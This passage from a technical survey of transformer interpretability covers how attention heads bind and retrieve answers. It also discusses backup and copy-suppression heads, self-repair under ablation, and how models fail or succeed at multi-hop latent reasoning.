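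The model can find an answer by searching for the word it was paired with or by following a pointer to the answer itself. Which method matters more depends on where the answer lies within its group, because attention only goes backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "tea" can record that it goes with Tim, so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by looking for Tim's name. But the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea" because "tea" comes later. For "Who loves tea?", the model instead copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". The word "tea" in the question picks up this pointer, which then reaches the final position and leads back to "Tim".

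The reflexive result in the table might simply mean that the patch had already moved the word "pie" itself. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source prompt's answer to "cod", a word that did not occur in the original prompt. Patching at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", as expected if the state held a pointer, since the pointer would have nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did make the model answer "cod", so the model could name a word absent from the prompt.

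They also fitted a formula to the model's scores for each group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, whose width σ depends on the position, and each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights also depend on the group. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, this formula scored about 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than assigning every group the same probability (0.50).

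In all nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters, the positional signal was strong at the ends of the list and weak in the middle. Adding filler text between the groups weakened the lexical signal and blurred the positional one further, especially in the first half of the prompt. This might help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Position works best as a signal at the ends of a list, and a list of two has only ends. Experiments with only two candidates can therefore easily miss the other signals. A simple bias between two options could not explain how a patch selects one particular item out of 20. But the tasks with 20 items do not involve false beliefs, so they cannot show which kind of signal the divergence heads send.

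### Changing queries and keys separately

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested the match between pointer and address with three candidates. The prompt says that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. In Gemma-2-9B, they identified a group of "dereferencer" heads that help direct the heads that fetch the object.

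They first replaced only these heads' attention patterns at the final position. Patterns from a prompt whose answer was the first object instead of the second raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. Patterns from a prompt with different objects in the same order raised the logit of that prompt's answer, "egg", by only 0.26. The attention patterns therefore seem to encode the place to read from rather than the object.

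Next, they estimated the direction that distinguishes one binding ID from another, separately for the heads' queries and keys. They shifted the queries towards another box's ID, swapped the IDs in the keys, or changed both so that the queries and keys should match again.

| Change in Gemma-2-9B | Shift in attention | Shift in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Queries | 2.66 | 4.25 |
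| Keys | 2.08 | 3.51 |
| Queries and keys | −0.12 | 1.57 |

The attention column shows the change in the logarithm of the ratio of attention on the new pair to attention on the original pair. A shift of 2.66 multiplies that ratio by about 14. Changing either side alone redirected the heads. Changing both almost completely cancelled the shift in attention, but cancelled less of the effect on the answer.

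Changing the keys can also shift attention with almost no effect on the answer. Changing only the keys at the box labels shifted attention by 1.92 but the logit difference by just 0.04, while changing only the keys at the objects shifted the logit difference by 4.35. Attending to "Box S" evidently does little to produce "sock" unless the head also reads from the sock's position.

Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern much more weakly. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, changing the queries shifted attention by 0.18, about the same as a random direction (0.17), while changing the keys shifted it by 1.20. Changing both shifted it by 0.98. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama relies mainly on the keys, but their method captures only average differences along a single direction, so it may miss information that the queries hold in a more complicated form.

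### Splitting an attention score into parts

These experiments test signals that the researchers already had in mind. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from a head's attention score and ask what contributed to it. They use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a residual-stream state as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction that researchers try to label from the texts that activate it. If the features f_i have strengths a_i at the reading position, and the features g_j have strengths b_j at the position it reads from, then

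attention score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j · (f_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K g_j) + bias and error terms

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Kamath and colleagues call these contributions QK attributions and rank them by size.

In one example, Claude Haiku 3.5 has to choose the year in which World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. An earlier analysis had shown that the model copies "B" from the second option, but not why it reads from that option. The attributions showed that the relevant heads match on a "correct answer" feature in the keys at "1945". These heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly in a multiple-choice context. Weakening this feature at the second option and adding it at another changed the model's choice.

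This is a case of key composition, in which the keys mostly determine where the head attends. The query can be the same whichever option is correct, because an earlier computation has marked the correct one.

QK attributions explain the score before the softmax, so the largest term may not explain why a head prefers one position over another. Suppose that a feature for "answer option" adds 5 to the scores of all three options, while "correct answer" adds 2 to the second option only. The larger term explains most of the second option's score but none of the preference for it, because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change how attention is divided among them. The smaller term raises the second option's share of that attention from 33% to 79%. To understand why a head ignored the other positions, researchers have to compare the terms across positions, and Kamath and colleagues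 could find important inhibitory effects only by manual inspection.

Many models also add information about token positions directly to the queries and keys, so features of the residual stream do not capture it. The autoencoder leaves out part of each state, and in the World War II example, these errors hid how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) avoid the autoencoder but have to specify in advance what to look for. They average the products of query and key entries over pairs that match in some respect, such as order, and subtract the same average over pairs that don't. The difference shows which directions in the head's queries and keys respond to the match.

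They tried this on heads in Llama-3.1-8B that look up which of nine boxes contains an object. Order took up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object took up nine or ten. When they swapped both components between the keys of two boxes, most of the attention moved from the correct box to the other one. Swapping only one component moved less attention, and swapping the same number of random directions had a negligible effect. These components correspond to the positional and lexical signals in the 20-group experiments, but they do not account for the whole attention score. In one prompt, the components also partly favoured the wrong boxes, a conflict that can be invisible in the final attention weights.

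## Removing heads: necessity, backups and opposing heads

Much of the evidence that late heads matter comes from ablation. On both the rule-learning task and NoLiMa, removing enough of the top-scoring heads made a model fail completely, which shows that the model depends on those heads as a set. If removing a head changes little, it is much less safe to conclude that the model doesn't use it, because a model can use a head in every ordinary run and still give almost the same output without it.

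### Heads that take over

The first clear case of backup heads came from GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching and found that other heads were now writing the name. They picked the eight with the largest direct effect and called them backup name mover heads.

These heads behaved differently from one another in the normal run. Four already acted much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

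Wang and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a hypothetical model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one. Removing either circuit changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither is important. The experimenter would have to remove both to see that the model was using them. The joint ablation of name movers and backups described earlier is consistent with this example.

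Removing a broader group of heads can do far more damage. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang (2026) used only the model's weights to group heads by how well each one's output fits what the others read. Ablating one group, which contained all five induction heads and two of the three name movers, removed 94.7% of the model's in-context copying. In-context copying is a different task from choosing between two names, and the induction heads may account for much of the loss.

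### Heads that write against the answer

The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, do the opposite of name movers. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' output, 98% of names passed the copying test, compared with 12% for an average head. The heads seem like a defect, because removing either one's direct contribution improves the model's performance on this task.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", which is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression.

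The head's weights fit the description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. When the query represents a predicted token, the key that matches it best belongs to the same token in 95.7% of cases. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained. So head 10.7 suppresses whatever word the earlier layers are already copying with confidence, not just "Mary". Without the head's direct effect, GPT-2 small goes from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

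Copy suppression also explains part of the recovery after the name movers are removed. The negative heads then have less support for "Mary" to suppress, so their harmful contribution shrinks. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to this effect. By contrast, the backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops. It is unclear what they respond to, because removing the direction for "Mary" from the signal they read barely changed most backup heads' contributions.

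### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole layer at a time. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though the replacement could also have disrupted later layers.

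In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less when the attention layer supporting that token was ablated. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the response grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it.

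This Chinchilla model has backups even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, but it cannot be the general explanation. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

Removing a component can cause the same small loss whether a backup takes over or later suppression weakens, but the two cases imply different things about the component. If a backup takes over, the component's support did reach the output, and another component could have supplied it instead. If a later MLP was cancelling 70% of that support, most of it never reached the output.

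This kind of cancellation is common in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families, the exceptions being GPT-2 and Phi. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs averages about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means a complete reversal. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, so it may complicate the study of upstream heads more than the study of late ones.

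### Three logits supplied, one lost

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to individual heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the removed head's direct effect)

In the following invented example, a head supplies 3 logits to the right answer, but removing it costs only 1.

| Contribution to the right answer's logit | Before | After |
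|---|---|---|
| Removed head | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Backup head | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Negative head | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Everything else | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Sum | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| Logit after rescaling | 22.0 | 21.0 |

The self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. The backup head provides 0.6 of it and the negative head 0.4. The remaining 1.0 comes from layer normalisation, which divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which here raises every logit by 5% without any component responding to the removal.

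This last kind of repair is partly an artefact of measuring a single logit. Suppose removing the head leaves the wrong answer's logit at 18 before rescaling. Normalisation rescales that logit too, raising it by 5% to 18.9, so the right answer's lead falls from 4 to 2.1. Without rescaling, the lead would have fallen to 2, so normalisation restored a full logit to the right answer but only 0.1 to its lead.

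Rushing and Nanda measured single logits and found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only normalisation can compensate. On the tokens where a head contributed most, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of its direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Some MLP neurons also compensated. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

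Individual results varied a lot around the averages. On some tokens the right answer's logit rose after the ablation, and for some heads the direct effect did not predict the loss at all.

One possible explanation is that each layer refines a draft prediction in the residual stream. If one head doesn't do its job, the signal that the job is needed stays in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it. In support of this, when Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began moving names. The backups also move names in general text, even when no head has been removed. However, induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have backups of this kind, though the evidence is anecdotal. If this holds, ablation underestimates the importance of late answer-writing heads more than that of some of the heads that feed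 them.

### Writers and cancellers

Opposing heads also appear among the heads that carry information about a task. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule such as "A if the sum is above 7", and had them label a fifth pair. Wang selected heads whose output depended on the example labels, much as function-vector heads do, then patched each one and found that some supported the right label ("writers") and others opposed it ("cancellers").

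The tests covered two families of rules and six combinations of model and task. In all six, setting the cancellers' output to zero raised accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But the models' initial accuracy was only 55 to 61% with two possible answers, so cancellers might play a different part in tasks that a model does well.

Removing both groups of heads at once can hide the effect of each. In Pythia-410M, on one family of rules, removing the writers lowered the correct label's lead by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged.

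Ranking heads by the size of their ablation effect doesn't reliably identify either writers or cancellers. Across the three models, the top 20 on one family of rules included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the other family, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers.

The labels also depend on the task. When Wang removed one group of Pythia-410M's cancellers while the model was producing antonyms, the right answer's logit fell by 1.56, so these heads had been helping. Most cancellers have a writer in an earlier layer, which would allow them to suppress what it writes, but Wang did not trace a link between them.

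### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Results also depend on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing output.

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Can strongly change the length of the final vector |
| Mean | The average over a set of prompts | Keeps any support that is the same on every prompt |
| Resampled | The output from another prompt | Adds unrelated information, so single results are noisy |

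Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and checked how often normalisation amplified the remaining logits on the tokens where the head contributed most. It did so on 91% of those tokens with resampled ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed. When McGrath and colleagues used resampling, individual replacement prompts gave very different results, so they averaged over 15 of them.

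The choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse a conclusion. In Pythia-1B, on the second family of rules, setting the writers to zero cut accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, while replacing them with their averages raised it to 63.4%. Both methods lowered the right label's average lead, by 0.99 and 0.40 respectively. Accuracy can rise while the average lead falls because accuracy counts only whether the right label is ahead, not by how much. The exact cancellation in Pythia-410M also disappeared with mean ablation, which lowered the lead by 0.17 when applied to both groups. Removing the cancellers raised the lead in all six combinations with either method, so their effect on the lead is more robust.

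### Many routes to the same fact

Backups also exist at positions before the final one. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process a name before the model can retrieve a fact about it. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

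They first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the state at the name without changing the answer. On average, this was layer 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B. They then passed the name through only some of the layers up to that point. In the layers they skipped, they inserted activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer would be "English". If the model still output "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. The remaining paths had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding. In Llama, 33% of these paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 79% in Qwen.

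When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a different path to the same answer in 80.1% of cases for Llama and 82.7% for Qwen. In about a third of cases, the start of one path also worked with the end of the other.

The alternative paths were longer and ended later, and Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models ever use them in ordinary runs. The layer where the paths ended also depended on what the skipped layers received. In Llama, it was around layer 14 with the Bill Gates activations and around layer 18 with a copy of the name's latest state. The experiment shows that several sets of early and middle layers can prepare a fact for retrieval, but not that the late heads that retrieve the fact are equally replaceable.

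### Needing a head without knowing what it carries

Even a large, task-specific loss in performance after removing a head doesn't show what the head contributes. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four findings about a head: removing it harms performance on a task, a classifier can read task information from its output, restoring its output repairs the harm, and moving its output into another prompt changes which computation the model performs. The study tested Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

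In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on questions about adding and subtracting times, and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the most important head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then moved this head's output from one prompt into another. This raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209 when the output went from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, and by 1.338 when both prompts used the same operation. The head therefore seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than just the operation, which is plausible for a head in the first layer.

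Head 12 of layer 23, a late head in the same model, was important for arithmetic, but restoring it at the prompt's tokens repaired only 2% of the damage. It mattered mainly while the model was producing the answer, and further tests showed that its effect was not specific to arithmetic.

None of the heads that Quirke tested for transfer passed all four tests. The transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with at most five heads at a time, so the information might be in MLPs or in larger groups of heads. The transfers of whole layer states and of 22 divergence heads described earlier suggest that broader interventions can succeed where transferring a single head's output fails.

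### The same heads on other tasks and in other models

If retrieval heads formed a fixed set, heads found on one task should matter on others. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested this on eight tasks that involve extracting facts from companies' annual reports. In each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they removed the top query-focused retrieval heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight. Within each model, accuracy fell broadly across the tasks.

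The pattern did not carry over between models. The damage from removing one task's heads in one model explained only 2 to 15% of the variation in another. How much each task suffered was more consistent across models, with 18 to 59% of the variation shared. These figures compare tasks, not individual heads, but they suggest that some tasks are fragile whichever heads a model uses for them. Restoring the removed heads' original outputs recovered much or nearly all of the lost log-probability, while restoring control heads did not. By Quirke's standard, this confirms that the heads are needed for these prompts but does not show what their outputs would do in another prompt.

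Heads identified on one task also transfer only partly to other tasks in the same model. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that heads' retrieval scores for question answering were much closer to their scores for artificial versions of the same questions than to their scores for finding a citation. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) removed heads that help a model recognise the kind of task. In three Llama models, heads found on movie-review sentiment were essential for three other datasets but mattered less for two more. Heads involved in learning the task from its examples varied more between datasets.

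Which heads a model uses seems to depend more on what it has to retrieve than on the form in which the target arrives. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* reports that, in models that process sound and images, a string of digits engages largely the same heads whether it is presented as audio or as an image, while a different kind of target engages a partly different set.

### A fixed set or a role?

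These problems don't overturn the conclusion that late heads write the answer, because direct effects, patches between paired prompts and swaps of layer states also support it. Large losses from removing whole sets of heads are still informative, provided that removing random heads from the same layers does much less harm and the model can still do other tasks. Backups would usually make such losses smaller. Small losses are much weaker evidence, since they may reflect a backup, reduced suppression, rescaling or a head that does nothing. Exact rankings by ablation effect are also unreliable, especially when they ignore whether a head helps or opposes the answer.

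The evidence better fits a limited pool of heads that can retrieve answers than a fixed set that always does. Within a model, many of the same heads retrieve answers across related tasks, and their scores stay similar after further training. Which of them are active depends on the token, the kind of target and sometimes the particular answer, as with the head that retrieves "Cusco". It also depends on what other heads have already done. GPT-2 small's backup heads copy names in ordinary text, but contribute less on the names task while the name movers are active.

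## Tasks with several steps: when one retrieval must feed another

Late heads can fetch an answer only after the model has determined which item to fetch. This is a problem when determining the item requires another retrieval. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find that John Lennon performed the song, then that he was married to Yoko Ono. Researchers call each lookup a hop and Lennon the bridge entity, because he connects the two lookups but isn't named in the query. The reasoning is latent if the model answers without first writing down the bridge entity.

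The second lookup, for the spouse, uses Lennon as its input, so it has to happen in layers above the ones that found him. It also has to happen at "Imagine" or a later token, because "Imagine" comes after "spouse" in the text.

Suppose a model has 32 layers but can look up spouses only in layers 12 to 20 (these numbers are invented). If "Lennon" is ready after layer 9, all nine of those layers can use it. If it is ready after layer 18, only two can, and if it is ready after layer 22, none can, even though the model stores both facts and has ten layers left.

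The late answer-retrieval heads are poorly placed to supply a bridge entity, the intermediate result that a second retrieval needs. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, the answer heads for beliefs are so near the end that only the last few layers can use what they retrieve. Lookbacks can perform two lookups in one forward pass because the first finishes well before the second begins.

### Hopping too late

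Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this kind of failure in six LLaMA and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata. For each model, they removed queries it could answer by a shortcut, such as one it still answered with "Yoko Ono" when the prompt left out the song. They compared queries the model got right with queries it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly when asked separately.

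To find out when an entity appears, they used Patchscopes. They copied the state at one token and layer into another prompt, which lists names with short descriptions, and let the model continue. If the continuation described John Lennon, they counted Lennon as present in the copied state. They looked for the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" and for the final answer at the last token of the query.

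They also tested whether more layers would help, using back-patching:

1. They ran the query and saved the state at one token after a later layer.
2. They ran the same query again and inserted the saved state at the same token in an earlier layer.
3. They let the model continue from there, so that the partly processed state passed through some of the layers a second time.

The table gives results for four of the models. The middle columns show the average layer at which each entity first appeared.

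| Model (layers) | Bridge entity: right / wrong answers | Final answer: right / wrong answers | Wrong answers that back-patching the last token could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 | 56% |

Across all six models and both tokens, back-patching could correct 32 to 66% of the wrong answers. But a query counts as corrected if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 possible pairs. So the model could often have produced the answer with another pass through some of its layers, but nobody would know in advance which ones. For this reason, Biran and colleagues say back-patching is not a practical method.

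The order of the two hops is clear, but the evidence that a late first hop causes the failures is weaker. The bridge entity appeared later on wrong answers in four of the six models and slightly earlier in the other two. In 33 to 65% of wrong answers, the representation at the last token contained the right answer, so some failures seem to happen after the second hop.

It is also unclear whether the model passes "Lennon" to the last token and then looks up his wife there. In three of the models, the bridge entity became readable at the last token later, on average, than the answer did, so the last token might sometimes receive the answer, or something close to it, from the position of "Imagine". However, these averages cover different queries, because Patchscopes often finds only one of the two entities. Late MLPs are also involved. In LLaMA 2 13B, at least one MLP's output ranked the predicted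 word first for 68.5% of the correct answers, compared with 28.8% for attention layers.

### Why the upper layers fail

More recent work suggests that the second retrieval may fail because the upper layers have had too little training in it, as well as because too few layers remain after the first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but the two-hop training queries used only some of them.

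In the Lennon example, the model learned to answer new queries if its two-hop training had included the fact about Lennon's wife. It took longer when the fact about "Imagine" had appeared only on its own. But if the fact about his wife had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

The model had formed the bridge entity by layer 5 in both cases, but the higher layers had learned to do different things with it. For a single fact, such as "Lennon, spouse", the lower layers already find "Ono", and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues could use a linear map to predict the final state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly on single facts, but much less well on two-hop queries. Learning single facts therefore does little to train the upper layers to start from "Lennon" and find his wife.

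Two changes to the training supported this explanation, and both greatly improved two-hop accuracy. The first trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal states instead of words. The second ran one block of four layers twice in place of eight separate layers, so the second pass used the same weights that had learned the single facts. This looping is similar to back-patching, but the model trains with it from the start.

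General pretraining doesn't reliably teach this skill either. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models recalled single facts almost perfectly but stayed near random guessing when a question about a birth year required an extra hop through another person. The largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, began to do better, but 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Larger models trained on more text may well do better.

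### Answers that appear before the bridge

The order found on two-hop queries also doesn't always hold for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the final answer. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer appeared at the last token after an average of 4.2 layers, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject of the question only after 5.6. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity still appeared before the answer on average, but the model got both the answer and every individual fact right on only 42 four-hop questions.

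A model that hasn't found the first link can hardly have followed the whole chain by then. The last words of the question may simply activate likely answers, including the correct one. Liu and colleagues compare this to intuition. They selected questions for which the model could recall every fact, but it could still have guessed correctly.

They also corrupted activations to see whether these early signals affect the answer. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the last few tokens did more harm than corrupting them at the subject, especially on longer chains. In Llama 3, the subject mattered much more. GPT-J, the weaker model, therefore seems to rely more on early associations, while an answer that can be read from Llama 3's early layers may contribute little to its output.

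Longer chains are harder even when a model has learned every fact in them. Among questions that met this condition, Llama 3 failed on 41% of those with two hops and 59% of those with three or four.

### Chains in small trained models

A chain becomes easier to study when every link is in the prompt. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, used problems such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?" and asked how many layers a transformer needs to follow D links. Under simplifying assumptions, the answer is at least

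number of layers ≥ log₃(2D)

The minimum number of layers grows very slowly with the length of the chain. Five links need at least three layers, and 40 need at least four. Different positions can join neighbouring links in parallel, so the model does not have to follow the chain one link at a time. If the prompt adds "d = c", one layer can link b to 3 and d to b, and the next can combine these results to get d = 3.

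The proof assumes that one position can attend to another only if they already share some information, and that the first then receives everything stored at the second. It doesn't account for the limited capacity of real heads or the rule that attention only goes backwards, so real models may need more layers. With one link, the formula requires only one layer, but Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two.

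Muşat also trained small transformers on such chains, with random vectors in place of letters. When trained to output only the final item, all 64 models failed on chains of three links, regardless of their depth. Models succeeded only when they were also trained to output the intermediate items, which gave them easier tasks to learn first.

A 24-layer model with one head per layer learned to follow a four-link chain one link at a time. An induction mechanism in layers 14 and 21 learned to retrieve the first item. Heads in layers 22, 23 and 24 then learned, in order, to retrieve the next three, each reusing the earlier heads through serial composition.

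The details vary even between models trained on the same task. Muşat traced three 12-layer models that solved three-link chains. In all three, the first useful head connected the two items in each pair, but the rest of the circuit differed. Each model used four heads, although three would have been enough.

A task that seems to need several steps may not need heads that work in sequence. Adhikari's one-layer model, described earlier, picks out the name that appears once by adding the outputs of two heads, whereas GPT-2 small uses several groups of heads one after another. In the two-layer version, the first head also gathers information at the second mention of the repeated name, and the later head can use that information. However, the task had only six names and 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all 60, so the models' perfect accuracy doesn't show that they could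 handle new names.

Experiments on small models like these can prove that a mechanism is possible, or that a model needs some minimum depth under stated assumptions. They can't show which mechanism a large model uses, since even identical training produced different circuits. Muşat found that large language models answer five-link chains almost perfectly without writing any steps. They do better at this than at two-hop recall, probably in part because any layer with a suitable head can read a link from the prompt, while a fact stored in the weights may be available only in certain layers.

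### Fetching facts for a logical formula

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies chains in which the model must also compute something from what it retrieves. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. In the two-hop version, the model must first work out the truth value of an intermediate variable. The study covers 11 logical rules and four models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families.

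They sorted attention heads into three types by where the heads attend:

- Splitting heads, in early layers, attend to the commas that separate parts of the prompt.
- Transmission heads, mostly in middle layers, gather information within a part of the prompt and move it to that part's last token.
- Fact-retrieval heads, in middle and late layers, attend from the formula or the question back to the words "True" and "False".

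They then replaced the outputs of the top heads of each type with averages. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on prompts that state the facts first. Each number is the change in how much the probability of the right answer exceeds that of the wrong one.

| Heads ablated | 8 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.51 |
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.58 |
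| Random heads with none of these roles | +0.02 | +0.05 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads in Qwen3. That holds here when 32 heads are ablated but not when eight are. The roles were less distinct in the other model families. In Llama, ablating eight heads of any type did nearly as much damage as ablating 64, and in Mistral, random heads were also important.

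On harder problems, the late layers seem to read the original facts again instead of relying entirely on what earlier layers have passed on. Chen and colleagues changed one fact, then restored the original state at its truth value in late layers only. The harder the rule was for a model, the more this moved the output back towards the original answer, with an average correlation of 0.45.

These results all come from pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly both before and after a fact was changed. For Llama and Mistral, that was only 35 to 40% of pairs. Each prompt has two possible answers, so random guessing would get both prompts right a quarter of the time, and some of the pairs may reflect luck more than reasoning. Chen and colleagues also don't know what the MLPs compute at each stage, so how the model retrieves the facts is better understood than how it applies logic to them.

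### Finding only the first link

Heads that match words in the question can miss parts of a chain, because the question may mention only one end of it. Suppose a long text contains "A = 417", "B = A" and "C = B" in widely separated places, and the question is which variables have the value 417. Searching for "417" finds only the first statement. The search must then pick up "A" to find the second statement and "B" to find the third.

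*HeadMem*, a system that uses 16 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B to search a long text, shows this weakness. The model first reads the question without the text, and the heads' attention from the question tokens to stored keys selects 2,048 tokens of the text. The model then reads only those tokens and answers. In a test on chains of five statements, the selection never included all five.

With texts of 128,000 tokens, Llama scored 35.8 on these chains and Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.0. When the experimenters added the missing statements to the 2,048 tokens, the scores rose to 98.8 and 92.2. With the full text, the models scored 60.8 and 39.5. Both models can therefore combine the statements well once they have them in a short text, and most of the difficulty is finding them.

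*HeadMem* computes the heads' queries from the question alone, so they can't use what an earlier lookup found. In an ordinary run, a later head's query can include that result, so the same heads may be able to find more than the first link. The scores with the full text suggest that the models follow some of these chains, but far from reliably.

The 16 heads in Llama span layers 2 to 27, and the two best are both in layer 2. They are retrieval heads in that they locate relevant text, but not all of them are late heads that write the answer. The heads that Gema and colleagues identified with their answer-based ranking also matter for chained questions, since ablating them sharply reduced accuracy on MuSiQue.

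### Writing the steps down

A model can avoid much of the depth problem by writing out intermediate results, known as chain-of-thought. Once it has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text. Computation for the next token starts again at the first layer, so every layer can use the name, including those that store facts about his marriage. Latent reasoning is still useful alongside written steps. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model able to take two hops per written step could reason twice as deeply in the same number of steps.

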